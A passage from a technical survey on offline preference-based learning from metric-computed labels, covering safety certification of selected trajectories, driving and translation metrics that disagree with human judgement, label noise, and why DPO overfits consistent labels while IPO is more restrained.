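The method first learns a safety score from pairs of short clips, where each pair is labeled to show which clip is safer. A network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss gives a value to every state, and a trajectory's score is the average of its states' values. The policy then learns by imitating only the trajectories that score above a threshold.

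Selecting whole trajectories matters because step-by-step imitation can mix safe and unsafe behaviour. A ten-step task illustrates the paper's mathematical argument. Suppose a fifth of the recorded trajectories take the safe action at every step, and the others take it 70% of the time. Overall, 76% of the recorded actions are safe. If the state shows only which step the policy has reached, a policy that imitates these actions gets through all ten steps safely only about 6% of the time ($0.76^{10} \approx 0.06$). A policy that imitates only the fully safe trajectories always succeeds. Giving safe actions extra weight helps, but the weight has to grow with the number of steps.

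To choose the threshold, the program draws 200 trajectories at random and obtains a label for each, showing whether it went over budget. It begins with the strictest threshold, which keeps the top 15% of all trajectories, including about 30 of the 200 labelled ones. The goal is for at most 25% of the selected trajectories to be unsafe. If the true share were just above 25%, the chance of finding four or fewer unsafe trajectories among the 30 would be a little under 10%, and the chance of finding five or fewer would be about 20%. The method allows a 10% risk of wrongly certifying a group, so it certifies this one if four or fewer of the 30 are unsafe, but not if five or more are.

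After a success, the program tries lower thresholds, down to the top 70%, and stops at the first failure. It keeps the last threshold that passed. If $u$ is the true unsafe share of the selection, the guarantee is

$$\Pr[\text{certified and } u > 0.25] \le 0.10$$

where the probability covers the random choice of the 200 trajectories. If even the strictest threshold fails, the program returns a cautious selection without a certificate.

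#### How often it certifies

Haroon and Fleming obtained certificates on 4 of the 15 tasks, or 6 of 20 when they added five tasks from another simulator. Even on those four, success depended on which trajectories the program drew. When they repeated the draw hundreds of times, the certification rate ranged from zero on several of the 15 tasks to 65% on one, and averaged about one in seven. Among the nine tasks they studied most closely, allowing 40% unsafe trajectories instead of 25% raised the number certified from four to eight.

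A refusal can mean either that the selection is too unsafe or that 200 labels are too few to show that it is safe enough. On the most favourable task, about 360 labels would raise the certification rate to 90%. On tasks where every possible selection is more than 25% unsafe, extra labels don't help.

The program certified a selection that was over the limit in at most 7.8% of the repeated draws, within the guaranteed 10%. However, the error rate among issued certificates can be higher. On one navigation task, the program issued a certificate in only 5% of draws, and every one was wrong. On the most favourable task, 7% of certificates were wrong. A certificate is therefore much more reliable on a task where certification is common.

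The policies stayed within budget on 12 of the 15 tasks, including many where the program did not issue a certificate. Imitating every truly safe trajectory also met the budget on 12 tasks, but that requires a label for each trajectory in the dataset. With random selections of the same size, the policies stayed within budget on only one task.

#### Wrong comparisons and wrong safety labels

Haroon and Fleming also flipped up to 30% of the comparison labels at random. At the highest rate, the share of selected trajectories that were safe fell by 5 to 14 percentage points on the navigation tasks and by 38 points on a swimming task. The rate of false certificates reached 10% once but never exceeded it. The guarantee still holds because it depends on the 200 yes-or-no labels, which remained correct.

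This is only partly reassuring for metric labels. The benchmark's own cost function supplied both the comparisons and the yes-or-no labels, so the experiments resemble those with scripted labels. If a designer used one faulty metric for both, the program would count as safe any trajectory that the metric wrongly approved, and could certify a selection full of them. It would make more sense to compute the comparisons from a metric and have experts provide the 200 yes-or-no labels, which would take them less than seven hours at an assumed two minutes each.

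The comparisons add little to the results. A classifier trained on the 200 yes-or-no labels alone produced policies within budget on 11 tasks, compared with 12 for the full method. Training on all 200 labels leaves none for a certificate, but when they were split into 100 for training and 100 for testing, the classifier led to a certificate in 9% of runs, compared with 11% for the full method. When Haroon and Fleming used held-out comparisons to set the threshold, without any yes-or-no labels, policies stayed within budget on only 4 of the 15 tasks.

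#### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies to the training set, not to the policy trained on it. On the swimming task, 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, well below the 25% limit, but the policy's average cost was 59 against a budget of 20. Even a policy trained only on safe trajectories had an average cost of 37. Small imitation errors can lead the policy into situations that the selected trajectories don't cover.

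A policy can also keep its cost low by doing very little. On a simulated drone task, training on the selection reduced the cost to zero, but the reward fell from 383 to 42.

Haroon and Fleming ran each policy for 2,000 more episodes to obtain a guarantee for the policies themselves. They could then show, with 90% confidence for each policy, that the average cost was within budget on 10 of the 15 tasks. This guarantee is closer to what a user needs to know, but it requires running the policy, which outside a simulator would bring back the exposure to danger that offline training avoids.

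The certified data can still help other learning methods. Haroon and Fleming took an offline method that uses full reward and cost information and retrained it on selections from the four certified tasks. It stayed within budget in all 36 runs, although it had exceeded the budget by nearly half on two of these tasks when trained on all the data.

### Separate labels for success and safety

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) uses two kinds of label. A comparison marks which of two segments performs the task better, and a yes-or-no label marks whether each segment is safe. The method trains the policy directly on both, without a reward model.

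The method, PReSa, gives each segment $\tau$ a score $h(\tau)$, which adds up DPO's measure of how far the policy has raised each action's probability above the reference. A safe segment should score above the dataset average $z$ and an unsafe one below it. With $y = 1$ for safe segments and $y = -1$ for unsafe ones, training solves

$$\min_\pi\ -\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log P_\pi(\tau_w \succ \tau_l)\bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\bigl[\sigma\bigl(y\,(h(\tau) - z)\bigr)\bigr] \ge c$$

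Training fits the policy to the task preferences while requiring it to fit the safety labels to at least an average level $c$. Whenever the policy falls short of $c$, training gives the safety labels more weight. On one simulated task, raising $c$ from 0.55 to 0.95 reduced the cost from 1.94 to 0.09 times the limit, but also reduced the normalised reward from 0.35 to 0.19.

Gong and colleagues computed 10,000 preference pairs and their safety labels from a benchmark's rewards and costs. Their method, PReSa, kept costs within the limit on 14 of the 17 tasks in their main table. Imitation of fully safe trajectories, with labels based on the true costs, did so on 13.

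To label a segment, the program scales the task's cost limit to the segment's length. With a limit of 25 over 1,000 steps, a 100-step segment passes if its total cost is at most 2.5. In Haroon and Fleming's tests, imitating only the segments that pass such a check met the cost limit in just 2 of 15 tasks, which suggests that the other parts of PReSa's training matter.

PReSa uses all its safety labels for training, leaving none for an independent check. Gong and colleagues prove that the average fit to the safety labels on a large dataset will be close to the fit on new segments from the same source. They take this as assurance that a policy that appears safe in training will remain safe when deployed, but the proof does not bound the cost of the trajectories the deployed policy creates, which can differ from those in the dataset.

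The PReSa study also collected labels from people for two simulated driving tasks, crossing an intersection and making a U-turn. Human evaluators judged 85% of PReSa's drives safe, compared with 77% for a policy trained on a single overall preference that combined task success and safety. This suggests that separate safety labels may help, but with apparently 60 drives per method, the difference is only about five drives and could easily be due to chance.

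## Where metrics and human judgement disagree

A preference label computed from a metric is useful only if it usually matches the choice a careful person would make between plans, reports or translations. Metrics fail at this in several ways.

### How a metric can mislabel a pair

The simplest fault in a metric is an omission. PDMS, for example, does not check for red lights. Its successor still does not check for stop signs, and *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) warns that a plan that ignores a stop sign may score well.

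A metric can also include all the relevant factors but weight them wrongly. If a score gives lane position too much weight, a car that crawls along the exact centre of its lane can outrank one that drives slightly off-centre but keeps pace with traffic.

Sometimes no fixed weights are right, because the same manoeuvre is good in one scene and bad in another. Human annotators for *DriveJudge* approved of a driver who crossed a double yellow line to pass a stopped truck, but not of one who stayed in the opposite lane for too long. A score that ignores context counts both as lane violations.

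Finally, a metric can be inaccurate. COMET, a widely used neural network trained on human ratings, scores translations, normally between 0 and 1. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, gave it empty lines instead of translations. These should score 0, but their average scores ranged from about 0.32 to 0.54, depending on the languages and the COMET version. For one online translation service, 8 of 550 real German-to-English translations scored lower than an empty line. Output in the wrong language also scored well. When the target language was Russian, Ukrainian translations averaged 0.797, compared with 0.853 for the correct Russian ones and 0.463 for random Russian sentences.

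The numerical precision used to run a metric can affect how well it agrees with human judgement. Zouhar and colleagues stored the numbers in COMET, a translation metric, in 8 bits to make it run faster on a CPU. The average English-to-German score rose from 0.822 to 0.852, but the share of translation-system pairs that COMET ranked in the same order as human raters fell from 89% to 39%.

A labelling program can catch some of these faults. Zouhar and colleagues recommend setting the score to zero for empty or wrong-language output. It is much harder to screen out a fluent translation with a wrong meaning, or a driving plan that breaks a rule for no good reason.

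### Driving plans that people rank differently

The second version of NAVSIM replaced PDMS with the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score, or EPDMS:

$$\text{EPDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \text{DDC} \times \text{TLC} \times \frac{\sum_m w_m s_m}{\sum_m w_m}$$

The multiplied terms now include driving direction (DDC) and traffic lights (TLC). The fraction is a weighted average of five sub-scores $s_m$ for time to collision, progress, lane keeping and two aspects of comfort. Lane keeping is 0 if the car stays more than 0.5 metres from the centre of its lane for more than two seconds, and 1 otherwise. The benchmark also does not penalise a planner for failing a check that the human driver failed in the same scene.

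Song and colleagues first scored the human drivers, who are trained operators. On the test scenes, they averaged 1.00 for collisions, drivable area, driving direction and time to collision, but only 0.87 each for progress and lane keeping. Their average EPDMS was 0.90. These figures were evidently computed without the excuse rule, under which no human driver could fail lane keeping. In many of the low-scoring scenes, the driver had a good reason, such as moving over to pass a stopped vehicle or slowing down where caution made sense.

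Song and colleagues then searched for scenes where EPDMS was likely to be wrong. They paired the human driver's path with another plan for the same scene, which gave two groups of test pairs:

- In 663 pairs, one plan fails lane keeping, and the other passes it but covers at least 20 percentage points less of the possible distance.
- In 503 pairs, the human driver makes unusually little progress, and the other plan makes at least 20 points more. All other sub-scores are perfect for both plans.

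The paper's main author chose the better plan in each of 1,166 pairs, and EPDMS gave the higher score to the same plan in only 41.4% of them.

In the progress group, EPDMS always ranks the faster plan higher because nothing else differs. The author preferred the slower human drive in 304 of the 503 pairs. In the lane-keeping group, the author preferred the human driver in 608 of the 663 pairs. The overall figure implies that EPDMS matched about 43% of the author's choices in this group.

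Lane keeping has a large effect because it is scored as pass or fail. Weights of 5 each for progress and time to collision, and 2 for each of the other sub-scores, closely reproduce the human drivers' averages. With these weights, failing lane keeping lowers the score by 0.125, as much as losing 40 percentage points of progress. A car that waits behind an obstacle therefore ranks above one that fails lane keeping by steering round it, unless waiting reduces its progress by more than 40 points.

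The 41.4% figure doesn't apply to ordinary scenes, because Song and colleagues deliberately chose difficult ones. It also seems to depend on leaving out the excuse rule. With the rule, both plans would get full marks for lane keeping wherever the human driver left the lane, and the human drive would score higher because it was faster.

Few people would dispute the labels used to train DriveDPO, because the rejected plans nearly always hit something or leave the road. Disagreement about progress matters more when a program has to rank two safe plans or choose the preferred plan from many good ones.

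### Deciding which rules apply

Song and colleagues trained a vision-language model to choose between two plans using camera images, a map, and the scores for progress and lane keeping. Its choices matched the author's in 76.0% of the test pairs. A labelling program with access to the recorded path could have matched 78.2% without a model, by always choosing the human driver's path. The model's input doesn't identify that path, so the model still had to learn something about driving.

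*DriveJudge* keeps the EPDMS rules and uses a vision-language model to decide which of them apply in each scene. Suppose one plan steers round a stopped truck, fails the lane-keeping rule and makes 90% of the possible progress, while another stays in lane and makes 60%. If both are otherwise perfect, they score 0.844 and 0.875 with the weights above, so the second ranks higher. If the model removes lane keeping from the average, the scores become 0.964 and 0.857, and the first ranks higher.

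*DriveJudge* collected 33,577 two-second clips of human driving to train the model, mostly from segments with low rule scores. Annotators judged whether the driving was reasonable. If a reasonable clip scored badly on a rule, *DriveJudge* marked that rule as irrelevant to the scene. A second stage rewarded the model for ranking pairs of plans in the same order as the preference labels.

They tested it on DriveCritic's pairs after removing 304 in which neither plan was clearly better. The table shows how often each method matched the label for the remaining 862 pairs.

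| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| EPDMS | 56.5% |
| Closeness to the human driver's path | 70.5% |
| DriveCritic's model | 76.3% |
| DriveJudge, larger model | 82.8% |

DriveJudge's lead over EPDMS is large, but it is unclear who labelled the pairs and how many of those labels EPDMS matched. *DriveJudge* describes the labels as GPT-4 annotations verified by humans. Song and colleagues, who made the dataset, report that the main author labelled every test pair and that GPT-5 labelled only some of the training pairs. The EPDMS figures are also inconsistent, since 41.4% accuracy on the full set means 483 matches and 56.5% on the smaller set means 487. Removing pairs can't add matches, so the two teams must have used different scores or labels. They may have applied the excuse rule differently.

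In another test, *DriveJudge* scored 1,083 clips that annotators had judged reasonable or unreasonable. If we pick one clip of each kind at random, DriveJudge scores the reasonable one higher about 79% of the time, compared with 58% for EPDMS. Context therefore makes the score agree considerably better with the annotators, though DriveJudge still ranks about a fifth of these pairs incorrectly.

The new metric barely changes the ranking of planners. Of the eight planners the team scored with both metrics, only the third and fourth swap places, and their DriveJudge scores differ by just 0.001. A benchmark can therefore rank planners sensibly even when its metric mislabels many individual pairs. Neither team has trained a planner on its judge's labels, so we don't yet know whether the better labels lead to better driving.

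### Training translation models on metric labels

In *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization* (2024), Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues trained translation models on labels from CometKiwi, a version of COMET that needs no human reference translation, instead of labels from human judges.

Direct Quality Optimization starts with 8,000 English sentences. The model writes 65 translations of each, and the one with the highest CometKiwi score becomes the winner. The loser is picked at random from those that score more than 0.005 lower. The model is trained on these pairs with DPO, and the process repeats with new sentences and translations, for five rounds in total. Because it samples new translations each round, the method is not strictly offline, but its labels still come from a metric.

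Uhlig and colleagues held out three other metrics: the standard version of COMET, a second neural metric called BLEURT, and BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a human translation. On one test set covering 30 languages, COMET rose from 0.874 to 0.887, BLEURT from 0.761 to 0.779, and BLEU from 34.2 to 35.3. Professional translators marked errors in 100 Japanese and 100 Lithuanian sentences. Weighted by severity, errors fell by 17% in Japanese and 21% in Lithuanian, and both reductions were statistically significant.

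This is good evidence that metric labels can produce translations that people prefer. The labels covered only Chinese, German, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, so the improvement spread to other languages. However, the translators didn't check any of the five labelled languages, where faults in CometKiwi would have the most direct effect. BLEU fell only in Hindi, by just 0.4 points.

#### Checking the metric before using it

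Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics*, compared several metrics with human judgement before choosing one for their labels. Two linguists, one for English to German and one for Chinese to English, each rated five machine translations per sentence for 200 sentences. The team chose the average of two versions of xCOMET, a neural metric. The translation it scored highest was among those the linguist rated best for 47.0% of the sentences translated into German and 48.7% of those translated into English.

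These figures are less impressive than they look because the linguists often gave several translations the top rating. A random choice would have been right about a quarter of the time for German and over a third for English. From Chinese to English, always choosing Google Translate would have been right for about 57% of the sentences, more often than the metric was.

Agrawal and colleagues built MT-PREF, a dataset of about 18,000 pairs, by pairing the best- and worst-scoring translations from up to six systems, which made the labels easier to get right. One system, NLLB-54B, produced about 46% of the rejected translations, so a model can fit many labels just by avoiding that system's style.

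Training TowerInstruct-7B, a language model for translation, on the preference pairs with DPO alone raised its xCOMET score for translations out of English from 85.3 to 86.1. But its score on chrF, which counts character sequences shared with a human translation, fell from 52.3 to 49.9. Contrastive preference optimization (CPO), which drops DPO's reference policy and adds a term for imitating the preferred translations, raised xCOMET to 86.4 and chrF to 53.0.

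The linguists' ratings provide a better check than either metric. Before training, the model gave a higher probability to the linguists' best translation than to their worst for 53.3% of the sentences. This rose to 59.5% after CPO and to 58.5% after training only to imitate the preferred translations, so learning from the comparisons added about one percentage point, or four sentences.

#### When the labels favour a source

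In *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024) questioned the value of this kind of training. They used CPO on pairs drawn from the model's own translation, one by GPT-4, and the human reference. The table shows results for translations from English.

| Training | Labels from | xCOMET-QE | CometKiwi | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
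| None | None | 91.91 | 81.17 | 49.49 |
| Imitating the winners | xCOMET-QE | 92.38 | 81.67 | 50.28 |
| CPO | xCOMET-QE | 92.75 | 83.60 | 47.69 |
| CPO without human references | xCOMET-QE | 92.44 | 81.97 | 50.67 |
| CPO on the model's own translations | xCOMET-QE | 92.87 | 83.47 | 49.11 |
| CPO | chrF | 88.89 | 80.99 | 42.50 |

Preference training on xCOMET-QE labels raises both neural metrics more than imitation does, but lowers chrF. The lower chrF score doesn't prove the translations got worse, because chrF often disagrees with human judgement and the experiment had no human evaluation.

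The last row is stranger, because training on chrF labels lowers chrF itself by 7 points. This happens because chrF measures how closely each translation matches the human reference, so the reference itself wins every comparison, whatever its quality. The labels therefore only mark which translation a human wrote. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues removed the references from the pairs, training on chrF labels raised chrF to 51.11.

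Choosing pairs differently also removes most of the conflict between the neural metrics and chrF. When the team built pairs only from the model's own translations and tuned the quality gap within each pair, chrF fell by only 0.4 points, while the neural metrics rose about as much as before. Some of the damage that seems to come from the metric is therefore caused by how the pairs are built.

### Why a held-out metric can be a weak check

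As with CheXbert and the X-ray reports, a held-out metric can reveal only the mistakes that it doesn't share with the labelling metric.

Suppose each metric's score is the sum of three independent parts of equal size: true quality $Q$, an error $S$ shared by both metrics, and an error that only one of them makes:

$$M_1 = Q + S + E_1, \qquad M_2 = Q + S + E_2$$

If we select translations by $M_1$ and it rises by 3 points, then $Q$, $S$ and $E_1$ each rise by 1 point on average, assuming they are normally distributed. The held-out metric $M_2$ rises by 2 points, of which only 1 is real improvement. A third metric that shares no error with $M_1$ would rise by 1 point, matching the real improvement.

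Neural translation metrics are likely to share errors because many are trained on the same public ratings from annual translation competitions, and some also start from similar pretrained language models. If these ratings contain few examples of a certain mistake, every metric trained on them may miss it. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggest that similar training data may explain why xCOMET-QE labels also raise CometKiwi scores. The overlap is closer in Agrawal and colleagues' experiment, which uses one of its two xCOMET versions both to compute labels and to evaluate translations.

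Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, call this problem metric interference. They found that using a metric to filter training data or to choose among candidate translations strongly distorted scores for individual translations, even on related metrics that the system had not directly optimized. Their proposed correction, MintAdjust, ranked translations and systems more accurately than leading metrics for most of the language pairs they tested. Their experiments didn't include preference training, but it creates the same conditions, since one metric is used to pick the preferred translations and a related metric is used to score the result.

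More recent work usually combines several checks. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) selects translations with CometKiwi alone, then evaluates them with five other metrics and, for English to Japanese, with human raters. The five include xCOMET, which belongs to the same family as CometKiwi, and BLEU and a variant of chrF, which are not trained and so share no training data with it. These simpler metrics are less accurate overall, but they easily catch empty or wrong-language output.

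*Hierarchical Policy Optimization for Simultaneous Translation of Unbounded Speech* (2026) compares six quality rewards by training with each one separately and scoring the results with four metrics. People then evaluated the results for four of the rewards. The paper warns that nonsensical translations may get deceptively high scores because neural metrics are not entirely robust.

Human comparison remains the most convincing check. *Mending the Holes* (2026), which tries to stop models from exploiting translation metrics, asked people to compare its trained model with an existing one. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the trained model's translation in 42% of cases and judged 34% to be ties, leaving 24% for the existing model. From English to Kannada, the figures were 51%, 39% and 10%. Errors shared between metrics cannot produce this result, though people have their own biases.

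### Errors in human labels

Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. One person labelled all of DriveCritic's test pairs, and Song and colleagues didn't measure whether others would agree. That person was the paper's main author and had helped choose scenes where EPDMS seemed wrong. The *DriveJudge* team later judged 26% of these pairs too ambiguous to keep. In many of the ambiguous pairs, both plans were safe and differed only in a detail, such as whether the car crept forward or stood still.

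The translation study by Agrawal and colleagues used one linguist per language pair, so a disagreement between a metric and the linguist could reflect either the metric's error or that person's taste. The linguists rated about 10% of the English-to-German translation pairs and 25% of the Chinese-to-English ones as ties. They also flagged as many as a quarter of the Chinese source sentences as problematic, and a faulty source makes it harder to decide which translation is best.

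Good outputs are especially hard to rank. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) cites evidence from translation, image restoration and language-model judging that metrics become less valid near human quality. It also notes that human ratings of speech bunch together near the top of the scale, so it uses pairwise comparisons, which help people express any small differences that exist.

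A model that imitates human judgement can make errors that the metric it replaces does not. When Song and colleagues swapped the order of the two plans in each pair, their model changed its choice in 18% of cases. EPDMS scores each plan separately, so the order doesn't affect its labels. Those labels can still be wrong, however, and EPDMS will rank two equally good plans in the same arbitrary order every time.

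## How label errors reach the policy

Two metrics that each mislabel one pair in ten can still produce very different policies. Random errors mostly cancel out over a large dataset, but if errors recur whenever trajectories share some feature, the policy learns them as part of its task.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a careful judge would prefer the first trajectory of a pair with probability $p$, and chance then flips each label with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the trajectories contain. A label for the first trajectory comes either from an unflipped judgement in its favour or from a flipped judgement against it, so its probability is

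$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

If the better trajectory is preferred with probability $p = 0.8$ and labels are flipped at random with probability $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the recorded labels favour it with probability 0.74. The reward gap that the Bradley–Terry model infers falls from 1.39 to 1.05. Flips move the preference towards 50% but don't reverse it as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half. More data makes up for the lost information. For two closely matched trajectories, the same certainty takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels, which is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10% and 6.3 times as many at 30%.

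Random errors in metric labels usually come from measurement noise. They are rarely as uniform as this formula assumes, because noise mostly reverses pairs whose true scores are close, where a wrong label does the least harm. For example, if noise adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each plan's score, it reverses about 24% of pairs with a true gap of 0.05 and almost none with a gap of 0.333.

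More data doesn't correct a systematic error in the labels, and makes the error more likely to be reproduced. Suppose a metric ranks the worse plan higher in 60% of the pairs in which a car has to get past a stopped vehicle. A majority vote over 11 such labels will still favour the better plan about 25% of the time, by luck. With 101 labels, that chance falls to 2%, and with 1,001 it is practically zero.

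Metrics with the same overall accuracy can make different kinds of errors. If stopped-vehicle scenes make up 5% of the data, a metric that labels all of them wrong and everything else correctly is 95% accurate. So is a perfect metric with 5% of its labels flipped at random. With enough data, a policy trained on the randomly flipped labels drives correctly everywhere, but a policy trained on the first metric's labels mishandles every stopped vehicle.

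### Training on noisy labels

A designer who knows the flip rate can correct for it in the loss by applying the formula above to the model's prediction before comparing it with the labels. At a flip rate of 10%, a prediction of 0.8 becomes 0.74, so the model can match the noisy labels while still predicting the original preference. Label smoothing, a simpler alternative, replaces each label of 1 with a value such as 0.9. The loss is then lowest when the model predicts 0.9, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.2.

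Both methods assume one flip rate for the whole dataset, so neither can identify a group of pairs that the metric always gets wrong. The corrected loss can make the problem worse. If the assumed flip rate is 10%, labels within a group of similar pairs should agree at most about 90% of the time. When the wrong labels agree completely, the model fits them best by predicting the wrong preference with 100% probability. Smoothing limits the gap the model learns between the two options in a pair, but it does so equally for correct and incorrect labels.

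Other methods try to sort the labels. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model with four specialised sub-networks, called experts, and another network that weights the experts for each trajectory. One expert might learn to reward a stable gait and another to reward speed, so that a single network doesn't have to average the two. The paper compared this model with PrefMMT, which is the same network with one expert, and with an offline version of RIME, which filters out labels that its own predictions strongly contradict.

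They trained each reward model on the judgements of 100 crowdworkers, then used implicit Q-learning to train policies for simulated walking and running. PrefMoE averaged 84.3, PrefMMT 77.4 and RIME 67.3. When they flipped another 30% of the labels at random, PrefMoE kept 88% of its score, or about 74, while PrefMMT fell to 57.0 and RIME to 59.8. PrefMoE's lead over PrefMMT grew from 6.9 points to about 17, so it is fairly robust to random flips.

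The advantage depends on disagreement among the annotators. With labels from only 10 crowdworkers, PrefMoE and PrefMMT performed about equally well. RIME's filter didn't help on robot-arm tasks with fairly consistent labels, where RIME averaged 62.5% success and a similar model without the filter averaged 62.7%. Yuan and colleagues think the filter discarded informative labels from close comparisons.

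Labels from a single metric are like those of one perfectly consistent annotator. They contain no disagreement for PrefMoE's experts to separate, and the systematic errors look as consistent as the correct labels, so a filter has no basis for removing them. PrefMoE might be more useful for labels from several metrics, such as the two used for X-ray reports. It could represent their different criteria, but it would not identify which metric was right.

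### From a wrong score to a wrong action

The ideal policy for a reward $r$ weights the reference probability of each action by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. This formula shows how much a given scoring error changes behaviour.

Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to choose either of two actions. Their true rewards are 1.0 and 0.8, but the metric gives them 0.7 and 0.8, so it prefers the worse action by 0.1. The probability of the worse action becomes

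$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.1/\beta}}$$

The table compares this with a policy trained on the true rewards.

| $\beta$ | Worse action, metric scores | Average true reward, metric scores | Better action, true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 0.895 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 0.854 | 88% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 0.801 | over 99.9% |

The reference policy earns an average of 0.900, so training on the metric makes every policy worse. A large $\beta$ limits the damage, but it also prevents most of the improvement when the metric is right, as the last column shows.

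A good reference policy offers more protection against label errors. If it chooses the better action nine times out of ten, the trained policy chooses the worse action 23% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$, instead of 73%. At $\beta = 0.02$, the trained policy still chooses the worse action 94% of the time.

A metric with a tiny average error can still produce a very bad policy. In an example with 1,000 equally likely actions, 990 have a true reward of 1.0 and are scored correctly. The other ten cause a crash and have a true reward of −1.0, but the metric scores them 1.2. The average error is only 0.022. The reference policy crashes 1% of the time, while the optimized policy crashes 1.2% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 7% at $\beta = 0.1$, and over 99% at $\beta = 0.02$. This happens because the average error is measured over the recorded behaviour, and strong optimization moves the policy away from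 that behaviour towards the few actions that the metric overrates most.

### Why consistent labels strain DPO

These calculations use the scores as rewards, so the size of each gap still matters. Plain labels from a fixed metric record only the order of each pair, and that order never changes, so the best-fitting reward gap is infinite. The ideal-policy formula then gives the losing action a probability of zero, whatever the value of $\beta$.

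Training normally stops long before that point, but the policy can still move very far. Let $\Delta$ be the logarithm of the factor by which the policy has multiplied the reference odds of the winner over the loser. DPO's loss is then $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, which keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows. When $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, the probability DPO gives the label, reaches 99%, $\beta\Delta$ is 4.6. With $\beta = 0.1$, $\Delta$ is then 46, which is a factor of about $10^{20}$. If the reward gap were instead the metric's score gap of 0.1, the factor would be only 2.7. The length of training therefore restrains the policy at least as much as $\beta$ does.

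Human datasets often have only one label per pair too, so they don't avoid this problem entirely. But people give conflicting labels to similar pairs, so a network that treats those pairs alike learns a finite gap. Metric labels for similar pairs rarely conflict, except near the metric's thresholds.

Azar and colleagues identified this weakness and proposed identity preference optimization (IPO). According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), they argued that dropping the separate reward model also removes a source of regularization, so DPO can end up always choosing the same action. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives their general objective, which covers both methods. The policy maximizes a function of its probability of winning a comparison, minus a penalty for moving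 away from the reference policy. DPO uses the log-odds of winning, which rise from 4.6 at a probability of 99% to 6.9 at 99.9% and have no upper limit. IPO uses the probability itself, which can't go above 1.

*Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the resulting loss for a pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Bigl(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Bigr)^2$$

This loss has a definite target and increases again if the policy goes past it. With $\beta = 0.1$, the target is 5, so the odds of the winner grow by a factor of 148. With $\beta = 1$, they grow by a factor of 1.6. IPO restores the control that $\beta$ was supposed to provide, but it doesn't correct the label. If the metric ranks the worse of two equally likely actions higher, that action ends up with a probability of 99% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 62% at $\beta = 1$.

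#### Comparing the two losses

In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) compared the losses on a summarization task with human preference labels. They trained a 770-million-parameter language model and used a larger model to compare its summaries with the ones from before preference training. With DPO, the summaries improved for about 2,000 training steps and then became much worse. With IPO's squared loss, they improved at a similar rate and stayed good.

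By the end of training, $\Delta$ averaged 73.2 with DPO and 4.7 with the squared loss. Part of this difference comes from $\beta$, which was 0.1 for DPO and 0.5 for the squared loss. Multiplied by $\beta$, the values are 7.3 and 2.3. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the collapse to the shape of DPO's loss, which is almost flat at such large values, so a reasonable policy and an extreme one have nearly the same loss. They credit Azar and colleagues with a similar argument.

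DPO also lowered the probability of both the preferred and the rejected summaries, though the rejected ones fell faster, so the model must have moved probability to other summaries that nobody had compared. IPO reduces this problem without ruling it out. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that IPO controls only the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers in a pair. Suppose each answer has a reference probability of 10%. A policy that gives the preferred answer 1% and the rejected answer 0.007% has the right ratio for $\beta = 0.1$, so its loss is close to zero, yet it puts 99% of its probability on answers outside the pair. DriveDPO is partly protected against this because it keeps its pretraining loss and a separate drift penalty during preference training.

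IPO's squared loss also does not prevent overoptimization, in which a policy improves on its training signal while getting worse at the real task. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found overoptimization consistently with DPO, IPO and a third direct method, in models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. IPO is a sensible choice for metric labels because their consistency causes the problem it addresses, but it still needs early stopping and an independent check.

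#### Treating labels as constraints

When labels are noiseless, another option is to drop the Bradley–Terry model. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes a version with a reward that is a weighted sum of features. The weights must give the winner of every pair a higher total than the loser, by at least a small fixed amount. A limit on the total size of the weights keeps these gaps from growing indefinitely.

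One method suggested for labels from language models also suits a fixed metric. Its weakness is that it treats every label as a strict requirement on the reward. The reward then has to reproduce any systematic error, and a few random errors can make the requirements impossible to satisfy together.

### Choosing the best of many candidates

A metric's errors also matter when it selects the preferred trajectory. DriveDPO's preferred plan, for example, is the one with the highest target value among 1,024 sampled plans. That plan will tend to be good, but the metric will also tend to overrate it.

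Suppose each plan's score is its true value plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 1,024 scores averages about 4.6. True value and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average half of that top score, about 2.3, is true value and the other half is error. Selecting by score is still useful, since a plan picked at random has an average true value of 0, but selecting by true value would give about 3.2.

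More generally, with standard deviations $\sigma_V$ for the true value and $\sigma_E$ for the error, the error's share of the excess is

$$\frac{\sigma_E^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

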